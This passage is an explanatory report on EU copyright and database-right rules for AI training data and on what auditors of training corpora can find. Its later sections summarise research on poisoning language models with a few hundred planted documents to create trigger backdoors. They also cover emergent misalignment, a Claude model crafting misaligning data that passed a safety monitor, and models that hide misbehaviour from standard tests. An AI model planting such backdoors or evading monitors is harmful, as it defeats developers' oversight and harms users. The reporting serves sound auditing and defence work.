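Both exceptions come from *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), usually called the Copyright Directive. It defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 contains the research exception and Article 4 the general one.

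| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Access to the content | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Keeping the copies | Securely, for research, including checking results | As long as the TDM requires |
| Effect of an opt-out | None | Removes the exception |
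| Contract that bans TDM | Unenforceable | Can be enforceable |

Universities and research institutes can rely on Article 3. So can other organisations whose main goal is research, or education that involves research, if they are non-profit, reinvest all their profits in research or have a public interest mission recognised by the state. An organisation doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Libraries, museums and archives can also rely on Article 3, as cultural heritage institutions.

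Recital 11 allows research organisations to work with companies and use their tools. A university could therefore train a language model on a cloud company's computers. But Article 3 wouldn't let the company use the university's corpus to train a commercial model, because the exception covers only scientific research. The company would have to rely on Article 4 for its own copy.

Lawful access covers content available through a subscription or an open access licence and, according to recital 14, anything freely available online. A crawler therefore normally has lawful access to an open property portal, but not if it gets past a paywall without a subscription. Evading a block, as CV-Online accused Melons of doing, may also make access unlawful.

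A site may protect its servers against a university's crawler, for example by checking IP addresses, but Article 3(3) limits such measures to what security requires. The site could slow down a crawler that was overloading it, but it couldn't block all researchers because of a small extra load.

The rules on keeping copies are vaguer for companies than for researchers. Article 3(2) expressly lets researchers keep copies to verify their results. Article 4(2) lets others keep them only while they need them for text and data mining. A developer could argue that it needs the corpus for as long as it might train another model on it. But a strict court might expect the developer to delete the data when training ends, and outsiders could then no longer inspect it.

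Contracts also affect the two exceptions differently. Article 7(1) of the Copyright Directive makes any contract term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that a publisher can therefore require a university to subscribe but can't use the subscription agreement to prohibit mining. Article 7(1) doesn't mention Article 4, so a company that mines a database after agreeing not to can be in breach of contract. The agreement may also count as an opt-out, because recital 18 lets rightholders use contracts to reserve rights in content that is not publicly available online.

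### Extraction, re-utilisation and small takings

Both exceptions cover the database right. Articles 3(1) and 4(1) list Article 7(1) of the Database Directive among the rights they limit, and both permit "reproductions and extractions". Recital 8 also names the database right and gives the example of extraction when somebody converts data to a common format before analysing it.

But neither article permits re-utilisation, which means making the contents available to the public. The drafters seem to have left this out deliberately, since Article 5 of the Copyright Directive, which allows the "digital use" of protected material for teaching, lists the right to make works available to the public among the rights it limits.

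The difference between copying and publishing matters more to a crawler or dataset builder that publishes what it has collected than to a developer that keeps its corpus on private servers. Suppose a builder copies 900,000 of a property portal's million listings and puts them online for other developers. Article 4 may permit the copying, but the builder needs the portal's permission to publish the listings if doing so puts the portal's investment at risk. The same applies to a chatbot that makes a substantial part of the portal available through its answers.

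It is less clear whether a developer has lawful access if it downloads the listings from a builder that had no right to publish them. The developer can argue that the portal shows the same listings to everybody. That argument is reasonable for open web pages but fails if the builder obtained the listings from behind a paywall.

Another gap is that the TDM exceptions mention only Article 7(1) of the Database Directive, not Article 7(5), which prohibits repeatedly and systematically taking small parts that add up to a substantial part. Read literally, the exceptions would let a developer copy the whole portal in one day but not copy a random 2% every month until it had half.

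That result makes little sense, and a court would probably avoid it. The Court of Justice has treated Article 7(5) as a way to stop people from getting around Article 7(1). A developer that may take the whole database under an exception isn't getting around anything by taking it in portions. The older exceptions in Article 9 of the Database Directive also refer only to substantial parts, so the TDM exceptions may simply follow that pattern. Until a court decides the point, a developer has a slightly stronger defence if it copies a site once than if it returns every week.

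### Is training a generative model text and data mining?

The definition of TDM favours developers. It covers "any" automated technique for analysing text and data, and its list of what the analysis can produce is open-ended. Training adjusts a model's numerical settings according to patterns in the text, which is at least partly analysis. Recital 18 lists developing new applications and technologies as one purpose of TDM.

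The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also supports applying Article 4 of the Copyright Directive to AI training. It requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would be largely pointless if that article never applied to training. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, quotes a 2025 Italian law that goes further and expressly allows TDM "through artificial intelligence models and systems, including generative AI", under the existing conditions.

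Critics argue that generative models do more than analyse. A study for the European Parliament, described in Mondaq's *European Parliament's new study on generative AI and copyright calls for overhaul*, objects that training reproduces and absorbs works' expressive elements to produce new material of the same kind. It recommends clarifying or revising Article 4. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, takes a middle position. In its executive summary, reproduced in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *European Copyright Society opinion on copyright and generative AI* (2025), it accepts that the exceptions can cover "some operations" of training but says lawmakers could not have fully anticipated generative AI when they adopted them.

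*CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, says the AI Act settled the link between text and data mining (TDM) and AI training. But it points out that training involves more than TDM and that EU law has no exception for "AI training" as such. A developer therefore has to show that an exception covers each act of copying.

For the database right, the most important act is the developer's first storage of a website's contents, because this is when it extracts them. Article 4 permits the extraction if its purpose is TDM. A court might still apply the exception at this stage even if it accepted only the collection and cleaning of data as TDM. It might not if it looked at the final purpose and regarded producing new text as something other than analysis. The dispute about generative models therefore affects the scraping as well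 as the later training.

The objection about prose style or artistic expression is weaker for a database of prices or job advertisements. The database right protects the maker's investment rather than anyone's expression, and a model that learns how tractor prices vary with age is finding correlations, which the definition of text and data mining expressly includes.

### The three-step test

The critics' other argument relies on the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions that Article 7(2) of the Copyright Directive applies to the text and data mining exceptions. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the material, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests.

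The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that normal exploitation includes emerging and potential markets, citing a World Trade Organization panel decision on an American copyright exception. On this view, Article 4 can't cover all unlicensed training if the training competes with a licensing market. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* adds that a model's answers can replace the original works and so affect their normal exploitation, though replacement alone doesn't prove infringement.

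The argument about licences has the same weakness here as under the harm test, because almost any exception costs the rightholder a possible fee. Article 4 also lets a site preserve its market for licences by opting out. The argument about replacement is more serious, particularly for a small site that didn't know it could opt out or whose opt-out failed for technical reasons.

The three-step test also overlaps with the harm test in *CV-Online*. If courts refused to apply Article 4 whenever scraping seriously harmed a database, the exception would protect developers mainly in cases where the harm test already protects them. Article 4 is much more useful to developers if courts use the three-step test only to interpret the exception in general.

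### The Advocate General's answer in *Like Company*

Advocate General Szpunar considered these arguments in his opinion of 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, the publisher, says Google used its articles to train Gemini and in the chatbot's answers. It relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the Copyright Directive, which protects the investment in a press publication. Rijo reports that the publisher told the Court it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

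The Hungarian court asked whether training is reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. The question about reproduction, as quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025), refers to a model built on "the observation and matching of patterns", which resembles the definition of TDM. Szpunar advised the Court not to answer either question, partly for lack of evidence that Google had trained on the articles. He also reasoned that training is not an "online use" of articles, which is the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers.

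Szpunar nevertheless addressed the substance. According to the Court of Justice's press release, he considers that the TDM exception permits the use of protected material for training as a general rule. The headings of his opinion outline his reasoning. He first concludes that training involves acts of reproduction, so developers need an exception. He then interprets the exception by its text, context and purpose, and finds that the three-step test doesn't require a different result.

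Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training isn't reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and doesn't store protected expression. He adds that Article 4 would cover any temporary copies anyway. Whether training is reproduction matters less under the database right, because copying a substantial part of a site into a corpus is extraction whatever happens inside the model.

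Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that, in Szpunar's view, a developer relying on the exception may not take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or bypass technical protection. The developer must also respect valid opt-outs.

He treats chatbot answers differently. He thinks that retrieving an article to answer a question can infringe the press publishers' right if the chatbot gains access unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. It can also infringe if the answer copies the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, though facts remain free to use. He also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open have implicitly agreed to this use.

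A database maker can't simply apply this reasoning to its own claim. An answer that lists the current prices of 500,000 used tractors copies no prose, but it may still make a substantial part of a price database available to the public. Conversely, a close paraphrase of one page might infringe the press publishers' right while taking far too little to infringe the database right.

The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun deliberating but haven't set a date for the judgment. If they follow Szpunar's advice on the training questions, their judgment won't settle the scope of Article 4.

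### What if the model memorises its training data?

A developer can lose the exception's protection at a later stage, as a German case shows. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics and so contained copies of them, and that both these copies and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright.

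The court accepted that the TDM exceptions can cover the copying needed to assemble training data. But it held that they don't cover lyrics memorised in the finished model, because these copies no longer serve analysis and interfere with the authors' ability to exploit their work. By contrast, the judge in *Getty*, decided in London a week earlier, found no copies of Getty's works inside Stable Diffusion. The cases involved different models and evidence, so both factual findings could be correct.

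GEMA also sued Suno, which runs an AI music generator, in the same court. GEMA alleged that the generator produced music very close to songs such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The dispute therefore covers melodies and recordings as well as text.

The Munich reasoning helps database makers less than songwriters. Each song has its own copyright, so nine memorised lyrics are enough for nine claims. A job board would have to show that a model had memorised a substantial part of its whole database, and a few hundred advertisements out of a million would probably not be enough. The clearest case would be a small, expensive database that many other websites have copied, because models are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data.

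### LAION and the machine-readable opt-out

Under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, the rightholder must reserve its rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner". For content publicly available online, this means a machine-readable reservation. Recital 18 gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. The main dispute is whether a reservation written in ordinary sentences is machine-readable.

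Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, raised this question in a case against LAION, the non-profit that built the LAION-5B dataset. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website and used software to check whether the photograph matched its caption. LAION then added the link and caption to the dataset. The agency's terms of use, written in English, prohibited automated programs from accessing the site.

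The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. As REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* explains, the court held that creating the dataset was text and data mining for non-commercial scientific research, so LAION could rely on the German version of Article 3. Companies could use the dataset too, but that didn't rule out the exception, because LAION gave the dataset away for free and Kneschke hadn't shown that a company controlled LAION and had preferential access to its results.

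The court did not need to decide whether Article 4 also applied, but it suggested that the agency's opt-out, written in ordinary English, was machine-readable. The judges reasoned that it would be inconsistent to let companies build programs that understand language and then excuse them from using those programs to read an opt-out.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025, but disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out. It held that both exceptions protected LAION. The court said a machine-readable opt-out must be in a form that software can interpret and act on automatically. Kneschke hadn't shown that the technology available in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph, could do this with the agency's terms. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

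Both judgments concern the same photograph, but the same question arises for a database, because Article 4 applies one opt-out rule to all the rights it covers. An opt-out that was too hard for software to read in 2021 might be valid in 2026, so the outcome could depend on the year the copying took place.

Other courts also disagree about what makes an opt-out valid. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court found that news publishers had not validly opted out against HowardsHome, a news monitoring service, because their robots.txt files blocked only certain AI bots by name. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* says the first Hamburg judgment treated an opt-out as a message to people, while the Amsterdam court treated it as a protocol for machines. In *BoligPortal v ReData*, the Danish Eastern High Court also required an opt-out that ordinary scraping programs recognise.

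Cornelißen reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to opt out of text and data mining, and would accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them. That standard is sensible, but its practical effect depends on who has to find and read the terms. A crawler can find robots.txt at the same path on every site, whereas terms of use may be on any page, in any language and among unrelated provisions. A language model can read them, but doing so for the 40.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive would cost far more than checking one standard file on each.

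Robots.txt specifies which pages programs may visit, not what they may do with the contents, and a site that blocks only the bots its operator knows about remains open to others. Szpunar also accepts Google-Extended, a name that a site can block in robots.txt to keep its pages out of Gemini's training without removing them from Google's search results. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a joint robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal doesn't cover chatbots that retrieve live pages.

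A restaurant review site can opt out for its own database right, but the reviewers own the copyright in their reviews. If the reviewers haven't authorised the site to opt out on their behalf, a developer could argue that the site's opt-out doesn't cover their copyright.

An opt-out is unlikely to make earlier copying unlawful, because the exception depends on whether the rightholder had reserved its rights when the developer made the copy. But each new copy needs its own justification. If Common Crawl copied a job board in 2024, the board opted out in 2025 and a developer downloaded the archive in 2026, the developer made its copy after the opt-out. The developer might argue that it could rely on the robots.txt file from 2024. The Copyright Directive doesn't settle this, although its wording seems to better fit the stricter view that the 2025 opt-out covers the developer's copy.

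### What happens after an opt-out?

A valid opt-out removes the protection of Article 4. It doesn't create a new right to prohibit scraping, so the maker still has to meet every condition of the database right. For a developer that copies a website into a private corpus within the EU, the questions come in this order:

1. Did the developer copy the data for TDM, and did it have lawful access? If not, go to question 4.
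2. Is it a research organisation or cultural heritage institution that was mining for scientific research? If so, Article 3 permits the copying.
3. Had the maker validly opted out when the developer made the copy? If not, Article 4 permits the copying.
4. Did the developer take a substantial part of a protected database, or small parts that add up to one? If not, it has not infringed the database right.
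5. Did this put the maker's investment at risk? If so, the developer has infringed the right unless it had a licence. If not, the copying is lawful under the database right.

Suppose the invented job board from the discussion of harm opts out properly, but a developer ignores the opt-out and copies every advertisement to train a model. The board passes questions 3 and 4 but probably loses at question 5, because old vacancies in a training corpus take almost no visits away from it. The forum from the same discussion would have the same difficulty. For both sites, an opt-out is more useful under copyright, because copyright infringement doesn't depend on harm to an investment.

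Several customers of the price database might cancel their bulk feeds, which cost €30,000 a year each, and scrape the same prices from its website to train their models. The maker can use the lost income as evidence of harm if it has opted out. Otherwise, Article 4 may protect the former customers however much the maker loses. A maker that sells data to AI developers therefore has good reason to opt out before it has any evidence of harm.

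If the developer is a university doing research, Article 3 applies despite the opt-out. Neither exception covers publication, so a dataset builder can't rely on them to publish the prices even if there is no opt-out.

### The AI Act and the plans for reform

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights. The policy must cover identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, including through "state-of-the-art technologies". Article 4 also limits the database right, so an opt-out by a database maker should count, just as an author's does.

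The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs may apply where the database right doesn't. Under Recital 106, providers who offer a model in the EU should comply wherever they trained it. A developer that scraped a Latvian job board onto servers in Virginia might avoid a database claim and still have to explain to the European Commission why it ignored the board's opt-out. But a breach of the AI Act doesn't prove that the developer infringed the database right.

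The duty also covers the provider's policy, not the details of every copy. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt and not to bypass technical restrictions such as paywalls. Rightholders need a way to check whether companies keep these promises. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar points them to the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires.

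Many authors and publishers want stronger rules. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI that called for more transparency about training data and fair payment for rightholders. The resolution doesn't change the law, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The European Copyright Society had already asked the Commission to consider remuneration rights or other compensation. Either would depart from recital 17 of the Copyright Directive, which tells member states not to provide compensation for uses under the TDM exceptions because research mining causes minimal harm. That reason concerns research, so it is a poor argument against payment by commercial developers.

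The Commission is reviewing the rules and has asked for evidence for an impact assessment. In response, Euroconsumers urged it to preserve the present balance and avoid "restrictive rollbacks". The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in *Like Company* also warns against a hasty move towards a "licensing economy". The Society fears that Europeans would end up buying AI services from foreign multinationals while authors' consent and pay remained unresolved.

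If the EU replaced the opt-out with a requirement to get permission first, database makers would no longer lose because of a badly written robots.txt file, but they would still have to prove harm under *CV-Online*. A right to payment could help them more if it didn't depend on infringement. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the company that built a database should be paid as well as the people who wrote its contents, a question that proposals centred on authors can easily leave out.

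## What do auditors of training data need to see, and what have they found?

The access an auditor needs depends on how common a problem is and whether the auditor already knows what to look for. A random sample is enough to estimate how many CVs a corpus contains, but finding a few hundred planted documents may require searching all of it. Auditors of public datasets have found images of child abuse, passports and credit cards. Outsiders know much less about leading developers' closed corpora.

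### Six problems and five levels of access

At a minimum, a developer can publish a summary of its sources. It can also list the web addresses it collected, or run searches for an auditor and report the results. A random sample lets the auditor read some of the documents, and a full copy lets them read everything. The table gives the least access that would normally reveal each problem.

| Problem | Least access | Reason |
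|---|---|---|
| Illegal images | List of web addresses | The auditor can compare the images with known ones, if they are still online |
| Personal data | Random sample | It is common enough to appear in a sample |
| Hazardous technical knowledge | Search tool run by the developer | The auditor can search for specialist terms |
| Planted documents | Full copy | There may be very few, and the auditor doesn't know what they contain |
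| Test questions | Search tool run by the developer | The auditor has the exact wording |
| Material that teaches bad behaviour | Full copy | Its effect can depend on the rest of the data |

A summary can be enough if it names a dataset that somebody has already audited. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. When a researcher found abuse images in that dataset, outsiders therefore knew which models might be affected, which they could not have learned from a summary that mentioned only "public web data".

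A list of web addresses becomes less useful as pages disappear. When Hong and colleagues tried to download 12.8 million images from another public dataset in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, though all had worked about two years earlier. An auditor who works from such a list may not see the same data that the developer trained on.

If a model was trained on the questions in a benchmark, a standard test of ability, a high score may show only that it has memorized the answers. The natural way to check for this is to search the training data for the questions, but an exact search will miss any that have been translated or reworded. The auditor also has to trust the developer's search software, but can test it by searching for passages that the data certainly contains.

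A search can also show whether a corpus contains hazardous technical knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon, while a sample better indicates how much there is. Finding such material doesn't prove that the finished model can use it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists research on confining dangerous knowledge to one part of a model so that developers can easily remove it after training. If a developer does this, an auditor has to test the model as well as search the corpus.

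### How large must a sample be?

Planted documents are the hardest of these problems to find by sampling. Someone who wants to influence a model can poison its training data by publishing web pages for crawlers to collect. The pages may give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor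 did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models also saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

If a corpus contains 250 planted documents and an auditor draws a random 0.1% of it, each planted document has a 99.9% chance of being left out. The chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 22%. In general, for a sample that is a share *f* of a corpus with *k* planted documents, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

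The table below applies this to a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, the number Ai2 had left after removing duplicates for Olmo 3. The planted documents are invented.

| Sample | Documents in the sample | Planted documents expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.7 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1% | 97 million | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1.2% | 116 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10% | 970 million | 25 | Almost 100% |

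A 1% sample may not be enough to detect poisoning, because the auditor has to recognise two or three planted documents among 97 million. Software that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000 would produce about 9,700 false alarms. With a full copy, the auditor can also look for patterns across documents, such as the same odd phrase on hundreds of unrelated pages. This could expose a simple trigger, though not every kind of poisoning.

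The chance of drawing a planted document depends on the share of the corpus that the auditor examines. If 250 planted documents are enough to create a backdoor however large the corpus is, an auditor of a corpus 20 times larger has to examine 20 times as many documents for the same chance. The figure may not hold for the leading models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues got similar results in smaller experiments, though, including one in which the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

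### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known corpus audit was of LAION-5B, a public list of image links and captions that later led to litigation in Hamburg. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory started work in September 2023 after another researcher saw suspicious keywords in the dataset.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) mainly by hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and child protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images. Some hashes match only identical files, while others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match altered copies. Thiel also searched for images that resembled those already found, and used software that classifies images.

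The audit identified 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers did not view the images. They reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

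Random sampling would have been a poor method here, because a 0.1% sample of LAION-5B would have contained one of the 1,008 confirmed images on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. LAION had filtered the dataset before publishing it, so this audit is good evidence that a developer's own cleaning can miss serious problems.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION had computed hashes of its images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found and removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. It thinks most of the others were probably dead by then. Only one match came from a list of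 known web addresses and the rest came from image hashes, which suggests that comparing addresses alone finds very little.

LAION's upper bound of 2,236 holds only for images that its partners already knew about, and Thiel's audit had also found new ones. LAION concluded that current filters alone can't guarantee that a web dataset is free of abuse images. On a related problem, Cretu (2025) similarly found that current detection tools cannot remove every picture of a child from a dataset.

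Human Rights Watch also checked LAION-5B, looking for private information about children rather than abuse. It reported 399 links, and LAION removed them all as a precaution, although it could confirm the problem in only some of them.

LAION complained that it learned about Stanford's findings from journalists, one day before publication. According to LAION, Stanford had known about the images for weeks or months. LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner if Stanford had warned it, so the objection is reasonable: people could keep downloading the dataset in the meantime. Withdrawing the dataset also didn't delete the copies people already had, so LAION designed the new version to let them compare it with their copies and delete the links it had removed. Because LAION also removed millions of harmless links, the comparison doesn't reveal which of the removed links led to abuse images.

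### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion image links and captions, also built from Common Crawl's archives. Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to read text inside images and flag possible personal information. The software often flagged random numbers as identity or account numbers, so the researchers inspected the flagged entries by hand.

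They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and American social security numbers. Some of the documents belonged to children. Their most careful estimate concerned CVs and cover letters:

1. A keyword search produced 3,770 possible documents, and 3,634 of the images could still be downloaded.
2. The researchers looked at each image and kept 805 that were legible and not obviously fake.
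3. They searched for the people named, and confirmed 168 by matching at least three details, such as a job title or university, with an online profile or news report.

Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, 168 confirmed documents suggest about 168,000 in total. A different random sample might have contained 150 or 185, so Hong and colleagues give a range of 136,000 to 200,000. Even the top of that range is probably too low, because their search would miss a CV written in another language or belonging to somebody with no public profile.

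CommonPool's builders tried to protect privacy by blurring faces automatically. They knew the tool was imperfect because it had missed almost one face in ten when they compared it with a commercial product. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million faces were not blurred. The tool missed a face in 20 of 139 images that showed a face and came with text giving someone's full name and their religion, race or sexual orientation.

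Sampling worked well in this audit because personal data was common, but it can't show that a particular person's passport is absent from the other 99.9% of the dataset. The researchers also acknowledge that finding a passport in the data doesn't prove that a model will reproduce it. But people had downloaded the DataComp datasets over two million times, so any passport in them had already spread widely.

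### What can outsiders learn about closed corpora?

All these audits examined public datasets. LAION lists GPT, Claude and Gemini among the models whose developers don't disclose their training data or how they assembled it, along with openly released models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

Outsiders can sometimes get a model to repeat text it has memorised. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research that did this with ChatGPT and obtained personal information. A long, exact copy of an obscure web page is strong evidence that the page was in the training corpus, but failing to obtain a copy is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

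Audits of public datasets also provide indirect evidence about the data that closed developers use. These developers collect much of their data from the same web, so their raw data probably included passports and CVs too. Outsiders can't examine the filtered data, so they don't know how many of these documents remained.

Even invited reviewers may see very little. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future, because Anthropic has since described a higher level of access for independent evaluators. Such a review can find weak arguments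 in a company's report, but it can't detect abuse images or planted documents that the company has missed in its training data.

### What can reading the data miss?

An auditor can read every document in a corpus and still misjudge what a model will learn from it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which researchers fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on a smaller dataset, using computer code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. A careful auditor would notice the flawed code but might not expect it to change the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations.

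Other harmful data appears safe. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model for training data that could pass a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model. The monitor resembled those Anthropic uses on its real training data. After repeated attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker normally couldn't do. Anthropic also has other defences, but an auditor using the same kind of monitor would have approved the data.

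Auditors may not be able to judge a dataset separately from the rest of the corpus. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

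The researchers think the model had no reason to connect German with the name Michael because the first dataset always combined the name with lists of numbers. The model learned from the ordinary lists that lists alone did not go with German. A similar experiment used examples of an AI cheating on simple tasks. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when it received the same instructions as in the examples. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, that rate rose to 15.7%, but the rate with ordinary instructions stayed around 4%.

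This is a problem for audits because a corpus often combines data from several suppliers. Auditors who check each supplier's data separately could approve both the poisoned lists and the ordinary ones, even though the two together create a backdoor. Auditors therefore need to see the final mix. However, Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, and mostly fine-tuned them rather than training from scratch. In the German experiment, unrelated text did not produce the effect, so adding clean data isn't dangerous in general.

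Auditors may get better at predicting how a dataset will affect a model trained on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) created more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a fault such as deception or flattery. They scored forecasters on how often they gave a higher risk to a case where the fault increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1.

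Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they just read some of the data and gave a forecast. The best method scored 0.80. It used an AI auditor to rate how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, then combined those ratings with how common the fault was and how the model behaved before training. This method is much better than guessing, but too unreliable to approve a corpus on its own. The AI auditor also read datasets of only about 1,000 examples each, and the researchers measured the faults with multiple-choice questions rather than real conversations.

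Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the closer a test question was to the harmful training data in the original model's representations, the more likely the trained model was to give an evil answer. The average correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An auditor with the data and the original model could use this distance to choose which questions to ask the trained model.

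### Is it enough to test the model?

A developer could reasonably argue that auditors should examine its model instead of its training data. The public uses the model, and bad training data may not affect it. Predicting a model's behavior from its data is still unreliable, and Chen and colleagues accept that developers currently discover emergent misalignment by testing a model after training. Testing also avoids giving outsiders copies of private documents or other people's databases.

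This argument is strong for behaviour that appears in ordinary use. If a model often gives dangerous medical advice, a tester can find out by asking medical questions, without knowing which web pages caused the problem.

Testing the model is much less effective for finding backdoors. A tester who never types the trigger will see normal behavior, and there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor for this reason. The same problem can arise without a deliberate attack. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) refers to evidence that some attempts to correct emergent misalignment only hide it, so that the models pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues. These cues can come from the training data, so an auditor who has read the data has a better chance of testing the right ones.

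If a developer reports that its model scored 95% on a safety test, the score means little if the questions and reference answers were in the training data. New, secret questions reduce this problem, but the only direct way to check an existing score is to search the corpus.

Some problems with training data don't depend on the model's behaviour. An abuse image in a corpus harms the child it shows even if no model ever reproduces it, and a stolen passport that thousands of people can download harms its owner. Removing such material from a shared dataset also helps everyone who later trains on that dataset, whereas testers would have to examine each new model separately.

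## Would the right allow or block an independent audit?

The database right would usually allow a corpus audit. An auditor who only studies the data is unlikely to put anyone's investment at risk, so a claim would usually fail the harm test even if the auditor had copied a whole database. An audit that publishes much of what it examined would be harder to defend. No court appears to have decided a database-right claim against an auditor, so the arguments rely on cases about search engines, betting and AI datasets.

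### The developer and the websites

A developer could object to an audit if it holds a database right in its corpus. Normally, only EU makers can hold this right. The makers of websites could also object if the corpus contains a substantial part of their databases. They could do so even if the auditor never visited their sites, because taking data from somebody else's copy can still be extraction.

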